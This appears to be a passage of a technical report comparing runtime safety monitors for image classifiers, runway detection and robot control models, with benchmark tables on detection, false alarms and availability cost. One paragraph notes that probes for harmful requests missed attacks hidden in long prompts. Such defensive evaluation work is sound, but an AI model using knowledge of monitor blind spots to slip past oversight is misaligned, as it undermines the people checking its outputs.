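The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it hides the difference between A and B. B has the lower false alarm rate at 95 percent detection, but a service that can tolerate only 1 percent false alarms needs A. Neither measure depends on how common the bad cases are, so when attacks are rare, even a monitor with a good score can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Setting a threshold for 95 percent detection also requires examples of the bad cases, which a team may not have before deployment.

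### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that keep a monitor's benefits and costs separate. Each is an average over the test inputs:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it  
residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor  
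availability cost = useful work without the monitor − useful work with it

When all of a classifier's errors are equally harmful, a monitor's safety gain is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong and the monitor stops. Its residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor lets through, and its availability cost is the share that the model gets right but the monitor stops.

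Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and a team has to choose between a cautious monitor and a selective one.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Correct answers stopped | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 90 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| Selective | 40 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.009 |

The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, which is 0.10 here. The detection rate is the safety gain divided by the error rate, and the false alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct answers. The cautious monitor detects 70 percent of the errors with a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

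The less selective monitor stops 30 more errors than the selective one, but also 81 more correct answers. It is the better choice only if letting an error through is more than 2.7 times as harmful as stopping a correct answer. That is likely for a pedestrian detector but not for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

The measures also account for how severe errors are. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to evaluate a learned monitor because accuracy and similar metrics treat every mistake as equally hazardous.

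A monitor's test results can depend on how researchers define safety. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stopped it if the image lost contrast or the detected objects changed implausibly. They ran the same scene 53 times with different kinds and amounts of image damage. The monitor caught about 76 percent of the detector's errors on individual frames and raised a false alarm on about 9 percent of the good frames. However, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80 percent. A single alarm ended the run, which explains most of the difference. If the frames were independent, a false alarm rate of 9 percent would stop the car after about 12 of the 220 frames.

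In another of their tests, a monitor rechecked possible emergency landing zones for a drone. Its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard 0.195 when judged by the unsafe zones it rejected, but 0.108 and 0.212 when judged by where the drone would actually land. Rejecting a good zone can itself be dangerous, because a drone with no zone left switches off its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

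### A benchmark with near-random results

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, compared three monitors on 79 datasets. The first was the box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues. The second, ODIN, adjusts the classifier's confidence scores and flags images with low scores. The third, ALOOC, is a learned monitor that rebuilds each image and flags those it rebuilds badly. The datasets contained unfamiliar classes, noise, severe sensor faults, changes such as snow or rotation, and FGSM attacks. The researchers chose the monitors' settings using only familiar images, as a real user might have to.

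The monitors were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. Unlike accuracy, it does not reward a monitor for always choosing the more common verdict.

| Test | ALOOC | Boxes | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, with Belgian signs as unfamiliar images | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German traffic signs, FGSM attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
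| German traffic signs, heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German traffic signs, heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, FGSM attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

ALOOC was excellent at detecting snow on traffic signs but useless for snow on CIFAR-10, and the pattern reversed for fog. Success against one threat therefore did not carry over to other threats, or even to the same threat on different images. Across all 79 datasets, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the monitors and concluded that none was more accurate than a random monitor.

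The monitors also made results worse when nothing was wrong with the inputs. On ordinary German signs, the classifier scored 0.96 on the same scale by itself, but only 0.50 to 0.64 with a monitor that could cancel its answers.

The paper's false alarm rates and miss rates seem to be swapped. The snow and fog tests for traffic signs use the same unaltered signs, so ALOOC's false alarm rate should be the same in both. Instead, the listed false alarm rate is 0 percent for snow and 93 percent for fog, while the listed miss rate is 29 percent for both. The table above is unaffected, because swapping the two rates does not change the coefficient.

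These results were much worse than those in the monitors' original papers, partly because the test was harder. The ODIN paper had calibrated its monitor with examples of unusual images, and the other two papers had mostly used left-out classes from the same dataset as unfamiliar images. The benchmark also used a small classifier, with about 100,000 parameters, so its results are weak evidence about monitors for today's much larger models.

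### What a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss

Many of these tests reward a monitor for detecting unusual images, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that monitors should instead be judged on how well they detect the classifier's errors. It also points out that "unusual" has no exact boundary. In its example, a classifier is right on 93.7 percent of ordinary photographs, 80.4 percent after moderate brightening and 37.9 percent after extreme brightening. A monitor that flags every moderately brightened photograph does what many benchmarks reward, but about four in five of its alarms reject a correct answer.

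They tested the argument with two networks and 27 sets of unusual images, including unfamiliar classes, damaged images and attacks. Because they knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect detector of unusual images. Even when those images belonged to unfamiliar classes, which the classifier can never get right, this detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the images were damaged or attacked.

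A perfect detector of unfamiliar images still misses the ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, so the share of errors it catches depends heavily on the mix of inputs. With 10,000 ordinary images at 93.7 percent accuracy and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, there are 10,630 errors (630 ordinary images and all the unfamiliar ones), and the detector catches 94 percent of them. With only 100 unfamiliar images, which is closer to most real uses, there are 730 errors and it catches 14 percent.

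Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that the rankings depended on whether they counted detected errors or detected unusual images. The box monitor, for example, had the highest detection rate for errors but not for unusual images. The comparison favoured monitors that need a threshold, because each used the threshold that best balanced detection and precision. A team can find that threshold only with labelled failures.

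Defenders of detecting unusual inputs can reply that rejecting a strange image is a sensible precaution, because even a correct answer may be luck. This policy is reasonable where a rejection does little harm, but the comparison should still count that harm. Results also depend on the type of threat, since a monitor can catch most errors caused by snow but few caused by noise. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing a monitor on every threat that a safety analysis identifies.

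### Rankings for a chosen network and threat

*Monitizer* (2024) lets engineers run such comparisons on their own network. The tool includes 19 monitors, nine datasets and 15 networks, and can create damaged images automatically. Engineers choose a threat and the minimum share of ordinary inputs the monitor must accept, and the tool searches for the settings that detect the threat best.

The table shows the AUROC of five untuned monitors for a network that recognises handwritten digits. GradNorm measures how strongly an input would push the network's weights to change.

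| Change to the images | GradNorm | Mahalanobis distance | Confidence | Energy | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Higher contrast | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Rotation | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Japanese characters instead of digits | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

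GradNorm was the best monitor on noise but among the worst on inverted images. Its AUROC of zero there means it scored every inverted image as more normal than every real digit.

Some of the low scores probably come from a mistake in the setup. MaxLogit uses the network's highest class score, and Energy combines all the class scores but depends mostly on the highest, so the two should give similar results. Instead, their values add up to exactly 1 in every row, as would happen if one monitor's score had the wrong sign. The table is therefore weak evidence about which monitor is best. A wrong sign can't explain GradNorm's results, though, because reversing its score would only swap its successes and failures.

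Tuning a monitor to detect one threat better also changes how well it detects others. In one test, engineers could tune the monitors freely as long as each monitor accepted at least 70 percent of the ordinary digits. A monitor based on averages and standard deviations detected more of the unfamiliar images than any other, partly because it accepted only about 70 percent of the ordinary digits, while its competitors accepted more.

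### Runway detection and robots in 2026

More recent comparisons measure errors and drawbacks, and their results are discouraging. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three simple monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range. Another checks four image statistics: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). The third uses activation boxes. The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways not used in training. The final column is calculated from the published figures.

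| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Activation boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors stopped almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images, and the error rate among the images they accepted was barely lower than before. The boxes alone achieved nearly the same error rate while rejecting only 11 percent of images.

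The combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. However, monitors that raise alarms independently would have a combined gain of about 0.10 anyway. The researchers acknowledge that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

The ranking changed when they damaged the images. Each pair of figures below gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate, both calculated from their results.

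| Damage | Network's error rate | Image statistics | Activation boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 100% / 99.7% | 12% / 17% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |

The image-statistics monitor rejected almost every noisy or foggy image, including the many that the network classified correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare. Their argument is good for severe noise, where most of the network's answers are wrong, but weaker for fog. On noisy images, the box monitor raised alarms more often on right answers than on wrong ones, probably because the noise also disturbed the activations it relies on. Neither monitor was useful against medium frosted blur, even though the blur nearly doubled the error rate.

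*RESCUE* (2026) compares monitors for robots whose controlling model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It applies five common criteria for detection and timing, three of them versions of the AUROC, to 15 combinations of a monitor and a set of tests. The monitors met the criterion in 61 of the 75 cases. But in the main tests, which used capable robots, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. When a robot usually succeeds, many alarms interrupt a task that would have gone well.

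Monitoring was more valuable for deliberately weakened robots. One monitor reduced costs in three of six such tests, with the largest reduction where the robot failed 34 percent of the time. Responding to an alarm with a scripted recovery movement instead of an immediate stop and reset cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but monitoring was still not clearly worthwhile for the capable robots.

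### Which inputs favour which monitors

No published test compares all the approaches in this report on one model, so any general ranking would be a guess. However, existing results suggest where each kind of monitor is likely to work.

Simple monitors are a good choice when engineers can describe the problem in advance. Brightness and edge statistics detect strong changes to a whole image, and a rule can flag when a car vanishes between video frames. These monitors need no examples of failure, and a person can understand why they raised an alarm.

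Learned monitors do better when a failure depends on the meaning of an input and a team has many labelled examples. A harmful request can use the same words as a harmless one, so no threshold on simple statistics would separate them, but probes trained on such requests do so fairly well. Their advantage shrinks when new failures differ from the training examples. For example, probes trained on short prompts missed most attacks hidden in long ones. ALOOC, a learned monitor, needs no examples of failure because it trains only on ordinary images, but its results with snow and fog were just as hard to predict.

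Image statistics can't detect errors on ordinary-looking inputs, and the activation boxes found only a fifth of the errors on undamaged runway images. An auxiliary model or an error predictor is more promising for these errors because it is designed to detect wrong answers instead of unusual inputs. Published results are a particularly poor guide to how well monitors detect attacks, since detectors tested only against attackers unaware of them tend to look better than they are.

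In practice, what a team has available often narrows the choice before detection rates matter.

| Approach | Labels | Access to the model's internals | Computing time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | For a fixed test set | Needed for the strongest attacks | Many model runs per test input, repeated after updates | Accuracy under attack |
| Auxiliary model | None in use, some to measure shared errors | Usually none | About one extra model run per input | Alarm on one input, or a range for the error rate |
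| Proof of local robustness | None | Full access | From under a second to many minutes per input | Proof, counterexample or no conclusion |
| Rules for a run of inputs | None | None | Usually little, but more if the monitor searches many past inputs | Alarm naming the broken rule |
| Distance from training activations | For the training data | Activations | Usually milliseconds per input | Alarm or score for one input |
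| Statistics on a stream | None for tests on inputs, some or many for tracking errors | Usually none | Little per batch | Alarm on a batch, or an estimated error rate |
| Learned monitor | Usually many, including examples of failure | Activations for a probe, none for a separate classifier | From almost nothing to a full extra model run | Probability of failure or harm |

A company that rents its model and can't see the activations has to rely on an auxiliary model, rules, stream statistics or a separate classifier. The computing times are only a rough guide, because they vary greatly with the software and settings. Checking activation boxes took less than a millisecond per image in the original tests, but about 53 milliseconds in the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues. In that benchmark, all three monitors took far longer to run than the small classifier they were checking.
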